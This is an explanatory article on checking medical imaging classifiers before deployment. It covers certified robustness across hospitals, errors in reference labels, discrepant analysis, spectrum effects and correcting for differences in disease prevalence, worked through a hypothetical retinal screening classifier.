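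The better choice depends on how many corrupted images a clinic produces. If its images resembled those in the tests, adversarial training would increase overall accuracy only when more than about 37% of colon tissue images, or about 24% of retinal cross-sections, had such corruptions. Most clinics would do better to retake poor images. If robust training lowered both the sensitivity and the specificity of the hypothetical retinal classifier from 92% to 80%, missed cases in the hospital's 100,000 screenings would rise from 400 to 1,000, and false alarms from 7,600 to 19,000.

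Mouton and colleagues can't tell whether the lost patterns were faint signs of disease or quirks of the datasets. Losing quirks might not matter, since they might not hold at another hospital anyway. They also note that they used artificial corruptions, and that training the standard networks on corrupted images, which they didn't do, might have narrowed the gap.

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on lung ultrasound but not on ordinary chest X-rays. On X-rays, networks with adversarial training alone remained sensitive to a change in contrast. A method that combined attacked images with contrast-altered ones handled both kinds of change fairly well. It kept its accuracy on ordinary X-rays and mammograms but lost some on ultrasound.

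None of these medical experiments certified a network's robustness. After adversarial training, Mouton and colleagues' networks still classified 57% to 74% of images correctly under a strong set of attacks, while the standard networks got almost none right. Those figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. Certified training uses a verifier's bounds instead of attacks, and its effects can differ. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares the two on handwritten digits with 15 types of corruption. Certified training did better on images reduced to their edges, adversarial training did better on images with an added stripe, and both failed on changes in brightness. A vendor therefore can't use results for one kind of training as evidence about the other.

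### Robustness at a new hospital

A certificate for one photograph holds at any hospital, but the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier can certify may differ between hospitals. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, training networks on three of four image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and testing them on the fourth. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius for pixel changes shrank by only about 6% on the unseen style.

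The results were worse on medical images. When networks trained to recognise tumours on tissue slides from several hospitals were tested on slides from a new hospital, certified accuracy for pixel changes fell four times as much as it did for the image styles. For one adversarially trained network, accuracy on ordinary slides fell from 95.3% to 91.4% at the new hospital, while accuracy under attack fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. Checking only ordinary accuracy would have missed the larger drop. Even so, networks that were more robust at the original hospitals were also more robust at the new one.

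More recent tests give further reason for caution. The method of Fillioux and colleagues clearly outperformed the simpler methods on eight datasets that matched the validation data. On three datasets of organ images that differed from the validation data, their bounds on calibration often failed, and on one of the three their method was barely better than the simpler ones.

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested certified accuracy on non-medical images. In one experiment, networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour was a good clue to the answer in the training images, but the test images reversed this link. An ordinary smoothed classifier got 18.1% of the test images right, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 9.0% were both right and certified at an L2 radius of 0.2. Noise hardly hides a digit's colour, so many of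 the wrong answers were probably stable enough to certify.

Their own method looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sets of training images. It raised the two figures to 64.3% and 55.8%. The accompanying theorem extends a certificate to a new setting only if the network represents the relevant features the same way there, and nobody can confirm this from unlabelled images.

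The hypothetical retinal classifier could have a similar fault. If most of the vendor's diseased photographs came from a specialist clinic whose camera gives a redder image, the classifier might have learned to recognise the camera. Small pixel changes would rarely alter that clue, so the certificates could look excellent. The hospital would find the fault by counting correct and certified answers on photographs from its own cameras, separately for diseased and healthy eyes. This requires reliable labels for those photographs.

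## Checking the labels against which the classifier was judged

Reliable labels are hard to obtain because every diagnostic procedure makes some mistakes. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, but the needle can miss the diseased spot. Mathews, Cachay and colleagues (2010) therefore treated biopsy as an imperfect reference standard in *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology*, which evaluated a smear test for precancerous changes. Follow-up shows who later becomes ill, but the illness may have started after the image was taken. Many developers settle for cheaper labels, which come from a person reading the same image that the classifier receives or from a language model extracting the diagnosis from a radiologist's written report.

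Two sets of experts can disagree, even though expert panels are more careful than single readers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, took 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, which labelled 25 as showing osteoarthritis and 25 as healthy. A radiologist and two trainees graded them without seeing those labels. They judged 14 of the "healthy" knees to be borderline and 5 to be diseased, and 9 of the "diseased" knees to be borderline. It isn't clear which labels are better. Before the three readers discussed the images, their agreement on whether a knee was diseased was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

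The choice of labels changed the study's result. Fifty-one school students looked for osteoarthritis in the X-rays with and without help from a classifier. By the public labels, the classifier raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. By the panel's labels, which left 27 clear cases, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 borderline knees, where the classifier, trained on labels from the same collection, steered students towards the public labels.

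Certified accuracy also depends on the labels. Suppose the graders in the hypothetical retinal example overlooked referable disease in 10 of the 500 eyes they labelled healthy. If the classifier also outputs "no disease" for those 10 eyes and the verifier certifies those outputs, the vendor's 410 certified successes among healthy eyes include 10 certified missed diagnoses. The true certified sensitivity is then 430 of 510, or 84.3%, instead of 86%.

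### When the errors are independent

How much wrong labels distort the results depends on whether the classifier tends to make mistakes on the same patients as the reference standard. If it doesn't, the classifier detects the same share of people with the disease whether the reference standard found or missed them, and it raises false alarms at the same rate among healthy people whether the reference standard labelled them correctly or not.

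Write $Se$ and $Sp$ for the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ for those of the reference standard, and $\pi$ for the prevalence. The people labelled as diseased are a mixture. A share $\pi Se_R$ of the whole population has the disease and the right label, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)$ is healthy and has the wrong one. The classifier reports disease in a fraction $Se$ of the first group and $1-Sp$ of the second, so its apparent sensitivity is

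$$Se_{\text{app}} = \frac{\pi\, Se_R\, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp)}{\pi\, Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}.$$

The same reasoning for people labelled as healthy gives

$$Sp_{\text{app}} = \frac{(1-\pi)\, Sp_R\, Sp + \pi(1-Se_R)(1-Se)}{(1-\pi)\, Sp_R + \pi(1-Se_R)}.$$

The hypothetical hospital has 100,000 patients, 5,000 of them with referable disease. The classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are both 92%. The graders are good, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

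| Hypothetical patients | Number | Classifier agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, labelled diseased | 4,750 | 4,370 |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 1,900 | 152 |
| All labelled diseased | 6,650 | 4,522 (68.0%) |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 93,100 | 85,652 |
| Diseased, labelled healthy | 250 | 20 |
| All labelled healthy | 93,350 | 85,672 (91.8%) |

The apparent sensitivity is 68%, which would probably make the hospital lose interest, even though the classifier is as good as the vendor promised. The graders wrongly labelled only 2% of healthy people as diseased, but there are so many healthy people that they make up 29% of everyone labelled diseased. The classifier correctly clears most of these mislabelled people, and each correct result is counted as a missed case. Specificity hardly changes because only 250 of the 93,350 "healthy" labels are wrong.

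If half the people in the test set had the disease, the same graders would produce apparent figures of 90.3% and 87.9%. A vendor's evenly divided test set can therefore hide a labelling problem that becomes serious in screening. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated labelling by a language model in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. At 10% prevalence, if the language model labels every diseased patient correctly but also labels 10% of the healthy ones as diseased, a perfect classifier appears to have a sensitivity of about 53%.

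Certified sensitivity drops in the same way. If the hypothetical classifier gives certified correct answers for 86% of truly diseased eyes, its certified sensitivity measured against these labels would be between 61% and 64%, depending on how many of its false alarms are certified.

### When the classifier and the labels share errors

A vendor whose product does badly in a hospital could use the formulas to argue that its true sensitivity must be higher than measured, but the argument depends on the classifier's errors being independent of the graders' errors. Suppose the hypothetical classifier misses all 250 diseased people whom the graders missed and flags all 1,900 healthy people whom they wrongly labelled as diseased. With 150 further missed cases and 5,700 further false alarms, its true sensitivity and specificity are still 92%, but its apparent sensitivity is 97.7% (6,500 of 6,650)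 and its apparent specificity is 93.9%. If the classifier instead avoided the graders' mistakes as far as possible, its apparent sensitivity would be 65.4%, with the same true sensitivity and specificity and the same number of wrong labels.

A classifier and a grader who look at the same image are likely to make the same errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of classifiers for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33, the label was someone's reading of the image the classifier had received, and in one more the reviewers couldn't find out where the label came from. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting current disease. The choice of reference matters because much of the disease is invisible on an ordinary X-ray. When researchers examined the tissue of 67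 teeth from human cadavers, they found that a single digital X-ray had revealed only 27% of the diseased roots, while a three-dimensional scan had revealed 89%.

Alkhattab and Bokhary consider a classifier that agrees with 90% of dentists' "disease" readings and 98% of their "no disease" readings. If it responds only to what a dentist would see, it detects 90% of the 27% of disease that is visible and 2% of the rest, or 26% of the actual disease. They present this figure as a scenario, since a classifier might pick up signs that dentists overlook. They also found two evaluations of one commercial product family, in which its sensitivity was 92.3% against readings of the same X-rays and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that specialists read separately. The evaluations differed in other ways, and the first covered only 20 X-rays, so the difference in reference standard may not explain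 the whole gap.

Hiding the classifier's answer from the graders prevents *incorporation bias*, in which the result of the test being evaluated becomes part of its own reference standard. In the retinal example, that would happen if graders saw the classifier's answer before choosing a label. But hiding the answer does not solve the problem described above, because both the graders and the classifier will still miss a lesion that the photograph doesn't show.

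Training can increase the overlap between a classifier's errors and those in its labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents, describes how a network trained on frequent, consistent label errors learns them and becomes confident in them. Software that looks for wrong labels by comparing them with the network's predictions then misses these errors, because the predictions match the labels. A retinal classifier could learn its graders' habitual errors in the same way.

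Shared errors can also distort a choice between products. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests, but the bias was strong when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. A hospital comparing two vendors should therefore check whether either trained its classifier on labels from the same graders whose labels are now used to judge it.

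### A correction in the Chinese national screening programme

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much label errors affected the evaluation of a retinal classifier. They ran it on 736,083 photographs from a national screening programme in China, each labelled by trained graders. Its sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 79.6%, compared with 92.5% for an earlier version in the laboratory.

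Without seeing either result, ophthalmologists then re-read a random sample of the photographs on which the classifier and the label disagreed. The graders had labelled 880 of these as diseased, but the ophthalmologists found no referable disease in 560 (63.6%). The graders had labelled another 2,710 as healthy, but 140 (5.2%) showed referable disease. Severe short-sightedness, which changes the look of the retina, was the most common reason for a false "disease" label on an eye without retinopathy. The most common reason for a false "healthy" label was that the graders had overlooked laser scars from earlier treatment.

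Wang and colleagues applied these two error rates to all the disagreements. The corrected figures follow from their counts:

| | By the original labels | Correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, classifier reports disease | 36,401 | +2,990 | 39,391 |
| Diseased, classifier reports no disease | 9,339 | −5,943 | 3,396 |
| Sensitivity | 79.6% | | 92.1% |
| Healthy, classifier reports no disease | 632,457 | +5,943 | 638,400 |
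| Healthy, classifier reports disease | 57,886 | −2,990 | 54,896 |
| Specificity | 91.6% | | 92.1% |

The correction changes an estimated 8,933 labels, or 1.2% of the total. It has such a large effect on sensitivity because 5,943 of the changes fall among only 9,339 apparent misses. (The paper's abstract gives the corrected values as 92.5% and 98.5%, but those are the laboratory figures.)

The calculation assumes that a label is correct whenever it matches the classifier's answer. Most of the photographs, 632,457 of them, were both labelled and classified as healthy, and errors would be easiest to overlook in this group. Another grader had checked only 15% of the photographs that the initial grader called healthy. If 0.5% of the 632,457 photographs actually showed disease, the classifier would have missed 3,162 more cases and its sensitivity would be 85.7%.

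Wang and colleagues checked small samples of the agreed cases. They found errors in 2.5% of 200 agreed positives and 0.1% of 1,000 agreed negatives, and considered these rates too low to matter. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 90.5%. But the 0.1% rate rests on a single photograph. One error in 1,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.56%, which would lower the sensitivity to about 86%. If they had checked 3,000 agreed negatives and found no errors, the upper limit would have been about 0.1%.

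### Why re-reading only the disagreements is biased

Checking only the cases where a test and its reference disagree is called *discrepant analysis*. It can only make the test look better. When there are two possible labels, changing the reference label in one of these cases makes it agree with the test, so each correction reduces the test's error count by one.

The Chinese counts show that the improvement proves little. If a coin toss had replaced the ophthalmologists and changed half of the labels in each group of disagreements, the "corrected" sensitivity would have been 93.3% and the specificity 95.7%, both higher than the ophthalmologists' judgements produced. The re-reading is still informative because masked specialists found that one kind of label was usually wrong and the other usually right, which a rise in sensitivity alone would not have shown.

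In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference. They report that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Newer versions also re-examine a sample of the cases where the test and the reference agreed, but they say it isn't yet clear whether this removes enough of the bias. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with discrepant analysis. Manufacturers can still investigate disagreements without misusing the results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports what further testing found in the disputed samples but leaves the original sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

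The idea has returned with machine learning in place of the human referee. Gutierrez and Papa (2026), in *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, train five classifiers on the cases where a new measurement and an imperfect reference agree, and let them vote on the rest. If each source is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the error rate among agreed cases is

$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} = 3.0\%,$$

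so the agreed cases make good training material. In a test on 569 breast tumours with known diagnoses, where the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, the method raised accuracy from 85% to 97%. Random flips are independent by design, however. If the two sources made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the 15% of wrong labels would all remain. Gutierrez and Papa list partly independent errors as a condition and recommend the method only as a supplement to the main analysis.

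### Working backwards from plausible errors

If researchers have a rough idea of how often the reference standard is wrong, they can solve the earlier formulas for the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity. In bias analysis, they repeat this for a range of error rates to get a range of answers. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, used this method for a commercial classifier that looks for strokes on head CT. The reference standard combined two radiologists' readings with later scans and the patient's clinical course. By that standard, 201 scans showed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and the software flagged 119 of them, a sensitivity of 59.2%. It flagged only 2 of the other 1,218 scans.

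Halil and colleagues tried nine combinations of error rates for the reference standard. Three gave possible results, with a corrected sensitivity between 59.6% and 72.8%. The other six produced negative numbers of patients, because only two of the software's 121 flags were false alarms. If the reference standard had missed 3% of strokes, and the software had detected those as often as any others, three or four flags should have fallen on scans labelled as stroke-free. Halil and colleagues infer that the reference standard must detect more than about 98.3% of strokes.

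That conclusion seems too strong. The algebra ignores chance, which could easily produce two flags where three or four were expected. More importantly, the method assumes that the radiologists and the software make errors independently, even though they read the same scans. Up to a third of these strokes don't show clearly on CT in the first hours. If the reference standard found only 92% of strokes (the researchers' own starting estimate in a second analysis) and the software missed all the others too, there would also be very few apparent false alarms. The true sensitivity would then be about 54%, lower than the observed figure and outside the corrected range. A bias analysis should therefore include cases with shared errors, because error rates alone don't determine the direction of the correction.

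### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Latent-class models treat the true disease status as unknown and estimate the accuracy of several tests together from how often their results agree. Gutierrez and Papa credit Hui and Walter with showing how to do this for two tests in populations with different prevalence. Two tests have four possible pairs of results, and the four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, which is enough to determine the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences).

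Two tests in a single population give three numbers for five unknowns, so many answers fit equally well. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 samples from foot wounds, had this problem. Its two-test estimates depended on where the computer started its search, so the researchers disregarded them and added a third test, which gave them seven numbers for seven unknowns.

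The method needs two further assumptions, which *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* sets out for typhoid tests. The first is that each test is equally accurate in all the populations, which may not hold if their case mix differs. The second is that the tests make independent errors in people with the same disease status. The typhoid researchers thought this reasonable because their three tests react to different substances. In the hypothetical retinal example, a classifier and two graders who all read the same photograph would not meet this second condition. If a cloudy lens hid the damage from all three, their agreement would count in the model as strong evidence that the eye is healthy.

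Statisticians can add terms that allow for such dependence. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (2026) does so for two of four chlamydia tests, because both detect the bacterium's DNA by copying it. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* (2025) compares models with and without dependence for four algorithms that search patient records for pneumonia. Leaving out real dependence biases the estimates, but the right form is hard to choose. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different forms of dependence give different sensitivities and specificities even though each fits the data well. The hospital would therefore have to justify its choice of model by how the tests work.

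### Independent tests and follow-up

A better solution is to get information that the classifier doesn't have. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) compared the scores of three commercial chest X-ray classifiers with PET–CT, a scan that shows active tissue in three dimensions, and followed the participants for five years. All three classifiers gave higher scores to people whose PET–CT was consistent with tuberculosis. Of 18 people without symptoms who were diagnosed during the five years, 14 had a first scan consistent with current or inactive tuberculosis. The other four could have had disease that the scan missed or could have developed it later, so the scan and follow-up together still leave some cases uncertain.

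Because independent tests are expensive, clinics often reserve them for people the classifier has flagged. The cases it missed are then not counted. If the hypothetical hospital sent only flagged patients to a specialist, it would confirm 4,600 cases of referable disease, find no missed ones and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), a study of tuberculosis screening in Uganda, had a milder form of this problem. The researchers asked for a sputum test only from people with an X-ray score above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had to calculate accuracy under several assumptions about everyone else.

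The hospital can avoid such assumptions by also examining a random sample of the people whom the classifier cleared. In the hypothetical example, it cleared 87,800 people, 400 of whom have referable disease. If specialists examined 2,000 of them in person, without seeing the photograph or the classifier's answer, they would expect to find about nine missed cases. Finding nine would give an estimate of roughly 395 missed cases among all 87,800 and a sensitivity of 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 96%. The interval is wide for 2,000 examinations, but the estimate doesn't depend on whether the classifier and the original graders make the same mistakes.

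## Checking the patients: severity of disease and local prevalence

If the people in the test set have more advanced disease than the hospital's patients, the classifier will miss a larger share of cases in the hospital, even if the software and label quality stay the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues recount that Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a clinical study can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers called this spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer *spectrum effect* because accuracy really does differ between groups of patients.

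### Why accuracy depends on severity

Many diseases have no sharp border. Diabetic damage to the retina ranges from a few tiny bulges in the blood vessels to widespread bleeding, and a screening programme has to draw a line somewhere in that range. Every test makes small errors, which matter only when they move a person across the line, so wrong results are common among people close to it and rare among people far from it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many diseased people are just over the line, and specificity on how many of the others are just short of it.

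Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the measured trait followed a single bell curve with many people near the threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, diseased and healthy people formed two well-separated groups, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Prevalence can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both populations.

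Test sets often resemble the second population because of how researchers collect them. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 97%. Another study tests the general population and finds 72% and 92%. If a family doctor tested 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a bacterial infection, 97 of 124 positive results (78%) would be correct by the hospital study's figures. Only 72 of 144 (50%) would be correct by the other study's figures, so half of the patients who got antibiotics because of the test would not need them.

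Selection can also be unplanned. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious. A collection of skin images with biopsy results therefore has reliable labels but leaves out most ordinary moles.

### Measured differences between settings

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 French women, all of whom also had the reference examination. Among the 1,320 women attending for routine smears, 5% had the disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among the 461 women sent to a clinic because of earlier abnormal smears, 62% had the disease, and sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%.

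Applying the clinic's figures to routine screening would make the smear look much worse than it is. At 5% prevalence, the clinic's figures imply that 11% of positive results are correct, compared with 38% under the screening figures. A classifier can therefore be better for some purposes in a new population than its original test suggested, even if its sensitivity is lower there.

Part of the gap arose because the people reading the smears knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the same slides without that information and settled disagreements by consensus, the figures were 75% and 92% in screening and 89% and 77% in the clinic, so a substantial difference between the two groups of women remained. A classifier that receives only the image is more like these blinded readers than the original ones.

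Across 6,909 accuracy studies in Cochrane reviews, none of which recruited cases and controls separately, tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity where the disease was more common. When the studies were divided into quarters by prevalence, the odds that a diseased person tested positive were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 times as high in the second, third and highest quarters as in the lowest. The odds that a healthy person tested negative were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

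Severity is a plausible explanation, since places with more disease often have sicker patients. But errors in the reference standard can produce the same pattern with no change in the test, as the hypothetical retinal graders' mistakes did. Studies may also use different thresholds or define the disease differently. The pooled data can't separate these causes, so a hospital shouldn't use the odds ratios to adjust a vendor's figures.

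Retinal screening is a clearer case because researchers grade the severity of the disease. Vassallo and colleagues' counts imply that the Italian classifier flagged 53% of people with mild retinopathy and 19% of those with none. In Lodi, 16% of non-referable patients had mild retinopathy, and the classifier's specificity for referable disease was 76%. If 40% of a clinic's non-referable patients had mild retinopathy and the classifier flagged each group at the same rate, its specificity would fall to about 68%.

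The software's results also varied with age and type of diabetes. It flagged one in three patients under 65 and one in two with type 1 diabetes, and light reflections in young people's eyes often caused false alarms.

### Certificates for early disease

A verifier can certify an answer only if the classifier's score lies further from the threshold than any allowed alteration can move it. Early disease tends to produce scores near the threshold, so the classifier should make more errors and have fewer answers certified for patients with early disease.

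A simple model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the scores of people at one stage of disease follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier reports disease for scores above 0, and no alteration within the radius can move a score by more than 0.5. If the verifier certifies every answer that this limit allows, a group with an average score of μ has

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(\mu), \qquad \text{certified sensitivity} = \Phi(\mu - 0.5),$$

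where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Certified sensitivity counts only scores above 0.5.

| Hypothetical group with the disease | Sensitivity | Certified sensitivity | Missed, with a certificate for "no disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease (average score 2) | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Early disease (average score 0.5) | 69.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 80% advanced, 20% early | 92.0% | 84.7% | 3.7% |
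| 20% advanced, 80% early | 74.9% | 58.7% | 12.8% |

The mixture with 80% advanced disease gives roughly the hypothetical retinal classifier's sensitivity of 92% and certified sensitivity of 86%. Suppose the vendor's 500 diseased eyes had that mixture, because many came from a specialist clinic, but only 20% of the hospital's 5,000 patients with referable disease have advanced disease. The classifier would then miss about 1,260 of these patients instead of 400. Sensitivity would fall by 17 percentage points and certified sensitivity by 26.

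About 640 of the missed patients would have a certificate for "no disease", compared with about 180 with the vendor's mixture of patients. The number is higher because more patients with the disease have scores well below the threshold.

The model assumes that the same alteration limit applies to every image and that scores are normally distributed, though real scores may not be. A vendor can avoid these assumptions by counting correct and certified answers separately for each grade of retinopathy. A single figure for all diseased eyes can't be transferred to a hospital with a different mix of grades.

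### Prevalence on its own

Two places can differ only in the share of people who have the disease, with diseased people's images looking the same in both places and healthy people's images doing so too. Castro and colleagues call this *prevalence shift* and distinguish it from *manifestation shift*, in which the disease looks different. A vendor creates a pure prevalence shift if it builds an evenly split dataset from a screening programme by taking all the diseased images and a random sample of the healthy ones.

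Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the predictive values change. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}.$$

Among the hospital's 100,000 hypothetical patients, the classifier correctly flags 4,600 of the 5,000 with referable disease and wrongly flags 7,600 of the 95,000 without it. The positive predictive value is therefore 4,600 of 12,200, or 37.7%, compared with 92% in the vendor's test.

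Certificates put a lower limit on the positive predictive value under attack. Suppose somebody alters every photograph in the worst possible way within the radius, and the vendor's certified sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 82% hold for the hospital's patients. The classifier would still flag at least 4,300 diseased people and at most 17,100 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value could fall to 20.1% but no lower.

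| Prevalence, hypothetical retinal classifier | Positive predictive value, unaltered | Positive predictive value, worst case | Negative predictive value, unaltered | Negative predictive value, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 37.7% | 20.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The positive predictive value is 54 percentage points lower at the hospital than on the vendor's test set, without any tampering. An attack within the radius would lower it by at most 9 points on the vendor's images. The high negative predictive values in the lower rows are weak evidence of a good classifier, because a classifier that never reported disease would have a negative predictive value of 95% at 5% prevalence.

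In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program that looks for retinopathy of any grade. Staff at ten Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes, and 19 of the 336 images (5.7%) showed retinopathy. The program flagged 14 of these and 31 images without retinopathy, giving a positive predictive value of 31.1%, even though its specificity was 90.2%. Its sensitivity was 73.7% (95% confidence interval 51% to 88%). Removing photographs that specialists considered too poor to grade raised the sensitivity to 80.0%, so poor image quality may have contributed to the misses.

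### Correcting predicted probabilities

A classifier that reports probabilities learns them at a particular prevalence. If that was $\pi$ and the hospital's prevalence is $\pi'$, a predicted probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

This is Bayes' theorem with one prevalence replaced by another. For a prediction of 0.80 at 50% prevalence, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the denominator adds 0.20 × 1.9 = 0.38 to that. At 5% prevalence the probability is 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17. A clinician who saw the uncorrected 0.80 would greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

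*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that the correction requires the original prevalence. This should be the prevalence in the data used to set the classifier's probabilities, usually the training or calibration data. The hypothetical vendor's 50% is the prevalence in its test set, so if the training images had a different prevalence, the hospital would get the wrong correction by using that figure.

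*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a related correction on 30 medical image tasks. The correction adjusts each network's scores using estimates of the new prevalence and needs no labelled images from the new setting. It kept the probabilities well calibrated even when one class was ten times as common as another. On the 24 tasks with two classes, it reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, with both kinds of error weighted equally. Developers seem to neglect the problem, since only one of 53 publications that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

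The researchers created each new setting by drawing test images in different proportions from a single collection. Diseased images therefore looked the same at every prevalence, as the correction requires. The results show that the correction works when that assumption holds, but Godau and colleagues still call for validation on real data from each new setting.

### Estimating the hospital's prevalence

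The hospital may not know its own prevalence, but it can count how many people the classifier flags. If $q$ is that share, then $q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$, because flags come from detected cases and false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which two epidemiologists of those names published in 1978:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

In the hypothetical hospital, 12.2% of people get a positive result, so the estimated prevalence is (0.122 + 0.92 − 1)/(0.92 + 0.92 − 1), or 5%. Treating the 12.2% as the prevalence would more than double that estimate.

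The hospital's 5% estimate is less precise than it looks. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to rapid HIV tests, which were positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The hypothetical vendor tested 500 healthy eyes. With the same variance formula, the hospital's estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 7.7%. Screening another 100,000 people would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the vendor's sample of 500 eyes.

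### When severity changes as well

Both calculations assume that diseased people get the same range of scores in the new place as in the old one, and that healthy people do too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a machine-learning version of the Rogan–Gladen calculation and explains that it works well under prevalence shift because of this assumption. If a larger share of the diseased patients at the hospital have early disease, the assumption is false.

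In this example, 80% of cases are advanced in the vendor's data and 20% in the hospital, and healthy people have an average score of −1.4, which gives a specificity of 92%. A score of 0.63 then corresponds to a probability of 0.80 in the vendor's balanced data, which the prevalence correction lowers to 0.17. The true probability in the hospital is higher, at 0.26, because scores in that range are common in early disease. At a score of 2, the correction gives too high a probability, so no single adjustment for prevalence can fix both errors.

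The prevalence estimate is also wrong. If sensitivity in the hospital is 74.9% and specificity is still 92%, the classifier flags 11.3% of people. With the vendor's figures, the formula then gives a prevalence of 4.0% instead of 5%. If other eye diseases also reduce specificity to 88%, the estimate is 8.5%. A small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate because 95% of the people screened do not have the disease.

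Occasionally the result is impossible, which reveals the mistake. For *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* (2024), von Schrottenberg, Toussaint and colleagues gave 420 patients at German general practices two questionnaires for somatic symptom disorder, a condition in which physical symptoms cause excessive worry. An earlier study, in a clinic where 56% of patients had the disorder, had reported a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%. With that specificity, at least 30% of the patients should have tested positive even if none had the disorder. Only 9% did, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a prevalence of −54%.

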